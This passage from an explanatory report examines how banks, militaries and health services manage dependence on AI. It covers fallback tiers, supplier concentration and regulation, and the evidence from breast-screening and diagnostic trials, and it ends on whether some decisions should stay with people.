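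The classes also use different time limits. The fallback for a degradable AI has to work within the impact tolerance, but a replacement for a substitutable one only has to arrive within an "acceptable" time. A bank that needs six weeks to test and install another model might reasonably call its AI substitutable. Six weeks is fine if the supplier gives six months' notice before retiring the model, but not if the model fails without warning and the impact tolerance is four hours. The bank should therefore plan separately for the first few days and for replacing the AI permanently.

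### How a staff cut can remove a fallback

Shelby's first example is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. It is highly critical, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the assistant is degradable and belongs in tier 2. The danger is that the firm will cut the contact centre because the assistant works so well.

A hypothetical example shows when such a cut goes too far. A bank receives 6,000 queries a day, of which the AI answers 4,500 and people answer 1,500. Each person can answer 50 a day, so the bank normally needs 30 people. It decides it can tolerate a backlog of up to 6,000 queries and must be able to cope without the AI for three days.

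| People available | Queries answered per day without the AI | Backlog after one day | Backlog after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 13,500 |

The bank needs at least 80 people. With 60, it would exceed its tolerance on the third day, although the contact centre is still open and the bank's register may still list it as the fallback. Shelby calls a fallback like this "fictional". Unless the bank has another way to answer the queries, the assistant is now irreducible and belongs in tier 1, even though nobody has changed the AI.

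On an ordinary day, 50 of those 80 people have no queries to answer, so a manager looking for savings will soon think of cutting their jobs. The cut would seem sensible because it would cause no problems until the AI failed. The bank could instead give them other work, such as checking documents for new accounts, as long as they can move back to answering queries at short notice.

They also have to stay in practice. If 80 people can each answer only 40 queries a day because they are out of practice, the backlog reaches 8,400 after three days. Some may have lost the skill altogether, like the accountants who could no longer do the work their software had taken over.

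Shelby recommends testing fallbacks by using them, but a short test can mislead. If the bank switched off the AI for a day with 60 people available, it would end the day with a backlog of 3,000, well within its tolerance. It would see that the plan fails only if it worked out what would happen on the second and third days.

### When the AI keeps running but gets worse

In Shelby's second example, a bank monitors transactions with fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain size, then replaces them with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps the rules up to date, it can return to them, so the model is degradable. If it has scrapped the rules and has no other method, the model is irreducible and belongs in tier 1. A committee that considers only the model's accuracy could approve the change without noticing that the bank has given up its fallback.

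The model may also start to miss suspicious payments, or block legitimate ones, while still answering on time. This silent degradation can happen because customers change or because the supplier alters the model.

Shelby describes a bank that starts to attract a different kind of customer, for whom its lending model's scores become less and less accurate. Every applicant still gets a score on time, and the bank's monitoring shows no fault. If the impact tolerance counts only hours of downtime, the bank will never breach it, however many bad loans it makes.

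A tolerance for wrong answers needs a threshold and a way to measure it. Suppose the transaction model normally catches 90% of suspicious payments, and the bank counts it as failing below 85%. Each week, the bank tests the model on payments already known to be suspicious. With 50 test payments, the bank would get a false alarm about one week in eight while the model was working normally. If the model's true detection rate fell to 80%, the bank would fail to detect the problem about one week in five. With 500 test payments, each kind of mistake would happen less than one week in 100.

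The test payments can go out of date. If money launderers change their methods, the model could miss the new methods while still catching the old ones. The bank therefore also has to watch for changes in incoming payments and investigate a sample of those the model cleared. For loans, the bank may wait months or years to find out who repays. A change in the mix of applicants gives an earlier warning, although it does not prove that the model's decisions have got worse.

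Shelby suggests switching to the fallback when accuracy drops below an acceptable level. But if a bank's old rules catch only 75% of suspicious payments, switching to them as soon as the model falls below 85% would mean catching fewer. The bank would do better to investigate at 85% and switch at 75%, or earlier if the model is getting worse quickly. It could also run the rules and the model together and review any payment that either flags, if it has enough staff for the extra alerts.

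All this is harder when the model belongs to a supplier. Shelby concedes that a firm using a model through a supplier's interface cannot see inside it, and that the supplier may change the version without notice. The firm can still run its own test cases, so these are especially important for bought-in AI.

### When several services share a provider

In Shelby's third example, a firm uses a single outside provider's model for its customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of documents for new accounts. The firm may have a plan for losing each of these, but it will lose them all at once if the provider fails.

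In the contact-centre example, this could make the plan fail. The bank was counting on 50 people who normally check documents to help answer queries. If the provider's AI also does most of the document checking, the bank will need those 50 people for both jobs. If they stay with the documents, only 30 people will be left to answer queries, and the backlog will reach 13,500 in three days. Each plan works by itself, so the bank will find the conflict only if it rehearses losing the AI for both jobs at once.

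Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's applications and the model, so that the firm can change providers without rebuilding everything. Avoiding features that only one provider offers also helps.

Many firms can share a provider without knowing it. A bank can find out which of its own services use a particular model, but not how many other banks would lose it at the same time.

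### How concentrated is AI in UK finance?

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported the survey's headline result in October, and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gave more detail on suppliers. Figures for firms' AI use in earlier years come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

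| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the most important ("high-materiality") systems that come from third parties | No figure | 35% | 53% |

About 7% of the systems were high-materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. The number of high-materiality systems still rose because firms were using many more AI systems.

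Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24% said they had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Such firms may struggle to notice when a system gets worse without visibly failing. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and that share was expected to reach 63% within one to three years.

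According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026), three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure counts relationships, so it does not show how much work depends on each supplier or how easily a firm could leave one.

The survey is also fairly small. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they described their own systems. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported, so the shares of systems depend heavily on a few large users.

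### What financial authorities are doing

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their technology, keep control of their suppliers, report serious incidents and test whether their systems can withstand disruption. These duties cover AI that supports a financial service, because it counts as technology under DORA. The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but that does not delay a bank's duties under DORA.

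DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct oversight. The law firm Linklaters, in *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, put the number of designated suppliers at 19.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as critical only if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

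The Treasury took some time to use this power. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Treasury has since designated nine suppliers as critical third parties, in two rounds. The first, which took effect on 13 July 2026, covered the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

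None of the nine companies mainly develops AI models. The big cloud companies also sell access to them, but oversight covers only particular services that the financial system relies on. Designating a cloud company therefore does not necessarily bring its AI models under supervision.

Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that regulators can also require them to test how they would cope in particular scenarios and to assess their own compliance. These requirements may make failures rarer and shorter, but they do not give a bank another way to answer its customers. The FCA stresses that financial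 firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

Regulators have become more concerned about shared AI suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that dependence on a few providers of models and infrastructure could put the whole financial system at risk. The Financial Stability Board reached similar conclusions internationally. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that growing AI capabilities are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and connecting firms through shared technologies and providers.

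### A retirement, an outage and a ban

Firms can lose access to a model or the computers behind it in several ways, each of which calls for a different fallback.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then one of its most widely used models, from ChatGPT. It moved users to GPT-5 automatically, but many complained that the new model behaved differently, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. An office that had spent months refining its instructions for GPT-4o would have had to check whether they still worked, even though the service never went down and a firm that measured only downtime would have recorded no disruption.

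On 20 October 2025, a fault at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services disrupted websites and apps around the world for about 15 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, notes that the outage affected numerous financial firms. An AI that runs on a cloud service fails when that service fails. Unless a firm had a working copy of its service elsewhere, it had to wait or work by hand. The payments company Form3 runs its services on several clouds at once for this reason.

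In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense put the military's use of Claude in doubt. Anthropic had agreed in July 2025 to develop AI prototypes for the department under a contract worth up to $200 million. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes their disagreement over Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department then treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

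Here the customer turned against the supplier, so a promise from Anthropic to keep its service running would not have solved the problem. A military contractor could also lose access to a model this way without taking part in the dispute.

### Replaceable models in military systems

Wei and Shu argue that armed forces should be able to replace any commercial model they use. They worry that a supplier can affect what a military does without formal authority over it. The supplier might build restrictions into the model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It might also be the only one who can explain why the model refused a request. Over time, staff may adjust their expectations to what the model will and won't do.

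Their proposed system keeps the model separate from the decision:

1. Data enters with a record of where it came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more commercial models analyse it and return their results in a common format. They cannot issue commands.
3. Software controlled by the state chooses which model to use, checks how confident the result is, and switches to a fallback if necessary.
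4. The state's own rules determine whether anyone may use the result for this purpose and who has to review it.
5. An authorised person decides whether to act.
6. The system logs the model, its version, the instructions it received and what people did with the result, so that investigators can trace a mistake and staff can return to an earlier version.

Because every model returns results in the same format, the military can replace one without rebuilding the rest of the system. Allies could also use different models while following the same rules on records and human approval.

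Wei and Shu suggest that buyers of military AI should check whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They also want a plan for working without the model. A system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that continues unchecked, but the military still can't do the task.

The test is useful well beyond the military, and a hospital or tax office could apply it before signing a contract. The proposed design has less support because Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual and they keep the details of their own system secret. Others therefore cannot check how well it would work.

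A common format also makes it easier to connect a new model, but the new model may not perform as well as the old one. Two models could list the vehicles in a satellite image in the same layout, while one regularly mistakes buses for missile launchers. The military would have to test each replacement on the task before relying on it. State-controlled software also cannot make a model perform a task that its supplier trained it to refuse, so the military would need another model that can do the task and won't refuse it.

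Making models easy to replace weakens a supplier's bargaining power. This leaves a government less exposed to a supplier's arbitrary decisions, but it also lets the government get round restrictions that protect civilians. Wei and Shu treat state control as the goal, so their test does not help decide which uses the state should allow.

### What a second provider does not protect against

A contract with a second AI provider is a less reliable fallback if both providers depend on the same cloud service. Two providers that are each unavailable 0.5% of the time are each down for about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cloud service, that rises to nearly nine hours. An organisation therefore has to find out where each provider runs its models, as well as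 who made them.

When a popular model fails, thousands of firms may switch to the same backup provider within minutes. That provider may be overwhelmed and limit how much each firm can use. A bank that would need to send its backup provider 4,500 queries a day should reserve that capacity.

Having more than one provider doesn't help if the bank's own network goes down or the software that chooses between the models breaks. A single government order or change in the law could also bar the bank from using both providers.

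A second model does not necessarily help with wrong answers either. Automatic switching usually starts when a model stops responding, so it will not react if the model keeps responding but its answers get worse. The bank could compare the two models' answers on a sample of cases and investigate when they begin to disagree more often. But Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong, and the comparison would not reveal those mistakes. If the bank's customer records were out of date, both models would also work from the same bad data.

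An unused fallback may fail when the bank needs it. The instructions written for the first model may not suit the second, and an update may have changed the second model since the bank last tested it. The bank could send the second model 5% of ordinary queries all year round, so that staff would notice problems while they had time to fix them. This costs more than leaving the second contract unused, but much less than keeping 50 extra people.

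The bank may still need those people. They are slower than a second model, but they can answer the phone during a cloud outage. A second model could take over within minutes if only the first one fails, and trained staff could handle the most urgent queries if both fail. For that to work, the bank has to decide in advance which queries are urgent and who has the authority to declare that the AI has failed.

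## How far do hospitals and clinics let care depend on AI?

Hospitals use AI for tasks ranging from drafting letters to deciding how many radiologists should read a scan. Most medical schemes allow less reliance on AI as the possible harm grows, but researchers have rarely tested language models in real clinical work. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which nine took place in real clinical settings. The other 69 used test questions, past records or simulated work.

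### Three tiers for intensive care

A doctor in an intensive care unit (ICU) might use a language model both to write up a family meeting and to ask about a patient's falling blood pressure. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting such tasks into three tiers in Australian ICUs. A task's tier depends on how much harm an error could do, whether the resulting decision is reversible, and how much clinical judgement it takes to act on the output.

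| Tier | Example tasks | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting discharge summaries and handover notes, preparing teaching materials | The clinician reviews the output before using it and is responsible for the final text |
| 2 | Summarising a complex case before a ward round, interpreting guidelines, making checklists | The clinician checks the output against the patient's record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs treatment |
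| 3 | Drug doses, ventilator settings, triage, predicting survival, end-of-life decisions | No routine use, only governed research or formally supervised pilots |

Devanand and colleagues warn of "tier creep". A doctor might ask an AI model to tidy a handover note, then ask what the blood results suggest and which drug to give. Each question follows naturally from the last, but the doctor has moved from tier 1 to tier 3. Under the framework, clinicians should check from time to time whether they are still doing the task they started. Any output that informs a decision about a patient's treatment counts as at least tier 2, however the conversation began.

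Discharge summaries may not belong in tier 1, which is meant for tasks whose errors are easy to spot and unlikely to harm a patient directly. If a summary leaves out a blood thinner, the family doctor may not prescribe it again, and the patient could have a stroke. A hospital could leave the summary's wording in tier 1 but have someone check the list of medicines against the record, as in tier 2.

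The six authors based the tiers on a literature review and their own discussions. They acknowledge that no prospective ICU trials support the tiers, and they call the framework "hypothesis-generating". It is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that ICUs following it harm fewer patients.

The tiers depend on the consequences of an error, so a better model doesn't move a task into a lower tier. This leaves a hospital without a rule for when a tier 3 pilot has gone well enough to become routine care. The literature search also ended in January 2025, so the framework's account of what language models can do is out of date.

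### Levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they are allowed to do and requires different evidence for each level.

| Level | Example | What the AI may not do | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explaining what an MRI scan is | Advise on a particular patient | Whether the answer is accurate, complete and readable |
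| L1: extract and combine information | Listing the medicines in a discharge note | Work out a diagnosis or treatment | Whether anything is missing and each item can be traced to its source |
| L2: support decisions | Suggesting whether a patient needs an MRI scan | Order the scan or change the record | Whether its reasoning is consistent, its confidence is justified and its advice is safe |
| L3: act under supervision | Drafting the order for the scan and queuing it for approval | Send the order without a clinician's approval | Whether it uses the hospital's software correctly and leaves a full record |

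The two schemes give different results when a task needs little autonomy but could do a lot of harm, or the reverse. Listing a patient's medicines is L1, but leaving one off the list could be fatal in an ICU. An AI that drafts bookings for routine follow-up appointments would be L3, even though a receptionist could easily correct a mistake. A hospital can use the tiers to decide how much oversight a task needs and the levels to decide what to test. It would check the list of medicines for omissions, and the booking system for wrong patients and dates.

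Ye and colleagues also think that a medical AI should answer only when it is likely to be right and pass other cases to a clinician. They would prefer a system that is 99% accurate on 20% of cases to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of them. Out of 1,000 cases, the first would answer 200 and get two wrong, while the second would answer 800 and get 160 wrong. But the first would leave 800 cases for clinicians, so it would save much less work and would help little where clinicians are scarce.

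### How regulators grade medical software

Companies may need a regulator's approval before they sell medical software. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework that grades software from Category I to Category IV, the highest, by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in care.

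| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software's output is used to treat or diagnose if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It drives care if it guides the next step, for example by identifying patients who need more tests, and it informs care if it adds background that prompts no immediate action. Software that reads brain scans to choose the treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV. Software that gives the team treating that stroke background information about strokes could be in category II, although the patient is just as ill.

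These two considerations resemble decision consequence and model influence in the FDA's drug guidance. But the IMDRF category depends on how the manufacturer intends the output to be used. If a tired doctor acts on a figure the manufacturer meant as background, the software has more influence than its category implies.

In the US, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, it must meet four conditions set by a 2016 law:

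- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as patients' records and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals rather than to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify for the exemption from the FDA's device rules if it shows the doctor the guideline, allergy record and test result behind its suggestion. A program that tells an emergency team which drug to give during a cardiac arrest would not, because the FDA thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules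 against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may still miss a mistake, as the physicians Chanda and colleagues tested often did.

These rules also depend on a product's intended use, so they do not stop a doctor from asking a general chatbot about a drug dose. Devanand and colleagues report that ICU clinicians already use language models informally, so hospitals need their own rules.

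### Breast screening without most second readings

AI that reads scans fails the first condition, so it is a medical device in the US. Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on letting such AI do part of a radiologist's work. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could select the mammograms that needed a second radiologist.

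Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported screening worked:

1. An AI called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
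2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves.
4. The AI flagged mammograms with the very highest scores. The radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.
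5. Radiologists made the final decision about every woman.

The AI replaced the second reader for about 92% of the women in the AI group. It also gave the remaining radiologist extra help, so the trial cannot separate the effect of substitution from the effect of the added check.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
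| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a test on old scans, because the radiologists were screening real patients and the women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

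The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many are aggressive, and some were visible on the earlier mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the confidence interval excluded a rate more than 20% higher than without AI. The interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it met that standard.

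ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The measured rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, and only weak evidence that it was better.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues are encouraged that the AI-supported screening did not find more of the least aggressive type of early cancer. Following the women through later screenings would show more clearly how much they gained from earlier diagnosis.

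### Removing both readers

The MASAI trial did not test screening without radiologists. Jessie Gommers, first author of its final results, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

The radiologists corrected many of the AI's false alarms, calling back only 39% of the women whose mammograms had the extra-high-risk flag. If the programme had automatically called back everyone with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women because of their scores, more than three times the 1,110 it actually recalled. Radiologists also called back 169 women because of symptoms they had reported, which the AI could not detect from the images. A programme without radiologists would need someone else to follow up those symptoms.

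Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some support for going further. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, it found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did when an AI replaced one of them, and 2% fewer when the AI was the only initial reader. Both results were within the study's margin for being no worse. Even when the AI was the only initial reader, though, two radiologists discussed the mammograms it had picked out before anyone called a woman back.

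A programme could instead let the AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms and have radiologists read the rest. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes studies in which this approach removed between 20% and 70% of mammograms from radiologists' work. If the AI wrongly clears a woman, no radiologist has a chance to notice. A proper trial would have to leave the cleared mammograms unread and count the cancers that appeared later. Women in such a trial should know that a person might not look at their scan.

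### What screening programmes have decided

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported breast cancer screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A European expert panel takes the results of the MASAI trial as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a future in screening (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). Ireland's health service is still exploring it, prompted by rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the images (The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026)).

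England has chosen to run its own trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the £10 million trial, called EDITH, should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026) says that at least one radiologist will read every mammogram, and that the National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

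Another large trial may be worthwhile even though women in Sweden already benefit, because the MASAI trial used one AI, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. An AI can also behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset the score at which the AI raised an alarm because the new images differed from the earlier ones. A programme that adopts AI without a trial should at least make the same kind of check first.

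Updates raise a similar problem. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The newer version looks better, but it would change which women get a second reader, so a programme should keep measuring its results after each update.

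The trial also had a working fallback, as two radiologists read the 342 mammograms in the AI group that the software failed to analyse. If a programme cut its staff to match the reduced workload and then lost the AI altogether, it would need about 80% more readings to screen the same number of women. Most women could safely wait a few days for their results, but a failure lasting months would be much more serious.

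### When there is no clinician to replace

Devanand and colleagues' framework would keep language models out of triage. That makes sense in an ICU, where doctors are at the bedside. But a village six hours from the nearest clinic, like the island without a skin specialist, has no one for an AI to replace. If a child there has a fever, the parent may have to either guess how serious it is or travel six hours to the clinic.

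Tuberculosis programmes already use AI where radiologists are scarce. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has said they may use software instead of a human reader to check chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over for signs of the disease. The software has more influence when it clears people than when it flags them, because those it flags normally have a further test, which can correct a false alarm. If it clears someone who is ill, that person may go home untreated and infect others.

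The best-known recent field study of a language model in primary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), used a different baseline. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. During each visit, a tool called AI Consult read the clinician's notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal to show how serious any problem was, but the clinician still made every decision.

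Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians at the same clinics working without it. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results are a good reason to give clinicians a tool like this. But the physicians judged the visits from written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes. And because every patient saw a clinician, the study does not show how well the AI would work in a village without one.

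In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) used a baseline closer to the village's. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care. Some left out important details, and others did not follow the model's correct suggestion. Current models may be better at prompting users for missing details, but a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well it will help someone without medical training.

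A village health service would therefore have to test the AI with the people who would use it. The service would have little published evidence to draw on. Ferreira and Rosa found fewer than three studies from each of sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

AI can now diagnose difficult cases more accurately than many doctors, at least in simulations. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, October 2026).

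| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The case for relying on AI more widely is strong. The system had to choose its own questions and tests, which is much closer to a doctor's work than answering an exam question that supplies all the facts. The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases. The AI also did much better than the physicians on the emergency cases, so its advantage is not limited to rare diseases.

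The scores also limit how much a physician could add. If the AI solves 83 of 100 very hard cases, physicians can solve at most 17 that it misses. Physicians solve only 36 in total, so the AI solves at least 47 that they miss. A hospital that ignored such a system in its hardest cases could leave many patients with the wrong diagnosis.

But a simulated case leaves out parts of care that could change the result, because someone has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and put it into words. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automating a task from replacing a physician, who also has to examine patients, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the outcome. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine or be too confused to answer. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models' high scores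 nearly disappeared once ordinary people had to describe the problem.

The choice of cases matters too. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases with known answers, whereas many people who visit a doctor have something minor that gets better by itself. A doctor has to recognise those patients without sending them for needless scans. The emergency cases partly address this objection, but correct diagnoses in a simulation do not show whether patients would recover sooner or avoid harm.

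The comparison with generalists is fair for a small hospital where a generalist has to decide alone, but less fair for a large one, where the same doctor would send a very hard case to a specialist or discuss it with colleagues. Access to help can make a large difference. In an earlier version of Microsoft's test, published in 2025, physicians who could not use reference materials averaged 20%. The physicians and cases may have been different, so reference materials may not explain the whole gap between 20% and 36%.

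Under either reading, a doctor who has examined the patient and can supply the findings could use the system for a second opinion now. If the AI suggests a disease that the doctor had not considered, a safe test can often show whether the patient has it, and the patient loses little if the AI is wrong. Letting the AI rule out a disease and send the patient home is riskier, because doctors may not check again until the patient gets worse.

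Letting care depend more on AI would require a trial with real patients, as in breast screening. An emergency department could randomly assign patients to normal care or to care in which the doctor also receives the AI's diagnosis, then count missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths over the following months. If the doctors' changes to the AI's diagnoses did more harm than good, the hospital would have reason to test whether the AI should make some of those diagnoses alone.

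## Should some tasks stay with people however well AI performs?

Most of the schemes described so far could eventually allow an AI to diagnose patients without a clinician if a clinical trial found that patients did better that way. The schemes limit reliance on AI because errors do harm, so evidence of fewer or milder errors is a reason to relax the limits. Few people would accept the same reasoning for a criminal trial. People would still object that a machine should not send anyone to prison, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do.

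### Grounds other than performance

One reason to keep some tasks with people is that someone must answer for the decision. If a council wrongly takes a child from her parents, the parents can question the official responsible, complain about him or sue the council. Nobody can discipline a model, however accurate it is. But a person could answer for a decision without making it. The head of children's services could answer for an AI much as an airline's managers answer for its autopilots, as long as she can inspect it, change it and switch it off.

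The parents may also feel that they are owed reasons from a person. Better AI could partly address this concern, because it might explain a decision more fully than a busy official. But the parents would still not have been heard by a person who might have changed her mind. That matters far more to someone losing a child than to someone disputing a parking fine.

The law reserves some decisions for the holder of a particular office. A law professor cannot sentence a burglar, even if she would choose a fairer sentence than the judge, because she has no legal power to do so. An AI system would likewise need a change in the law to make such a decision, however well it performed. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 made a change of this kind. It allows a computer to make benefit decisions that would otherwise fall to a minister, provided an official is responsible for operating it.

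Finally, nobody can undo a mistaken use of lethal force. This reason for keeping a task with people is the one most closely tied to how well AI performs, since reversibility is part of criticality, and an AI that killed fewer people by mistake would weaken it. Some people also believe that a human being should have to weigh a death before causing it, and they would object however accurate the AI was.

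### The case for letting the better decision-maker decide

Reserving a task for people can do a lot of harm. Suppose a parole board reviews 2,000 prisoners who would not reoffend and wrongly keeps 300 of them in prison, while an AI would keep only 200. Insisting on the board keeps 100 more people in prison, and it is little comfort to them that a human made the decision. Accuracy benefits everyone the system judges, while having someone to hold responsible does little for anyone except the few who complain or sue.

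A person who makes the final decision may not add any judgement. An official who signs whatever the AI recommends makes the same mistakes as the AI and takes longer. The reasons she gives may be ones she thought of afterwards. An auditor can also run an AI on thousands of cases that differ only in the applicant's surname to see whether the name changes the result, but can't test a judge this way.

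This is a convincing argument against requiring a signature, and against reserving tasks for people where everyone agrees what a correct answer is. It is weaker where people disagree about what is correct. There is no record of the right sentence for each burglar, so an AI trained on past sentences can only be tested on whether it repeats them. Even for parole, someone has to choose how many harmless people to keep in prison to prevent one assault, however accurately an AI predicts reoffending.

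### When a score counts as a decision

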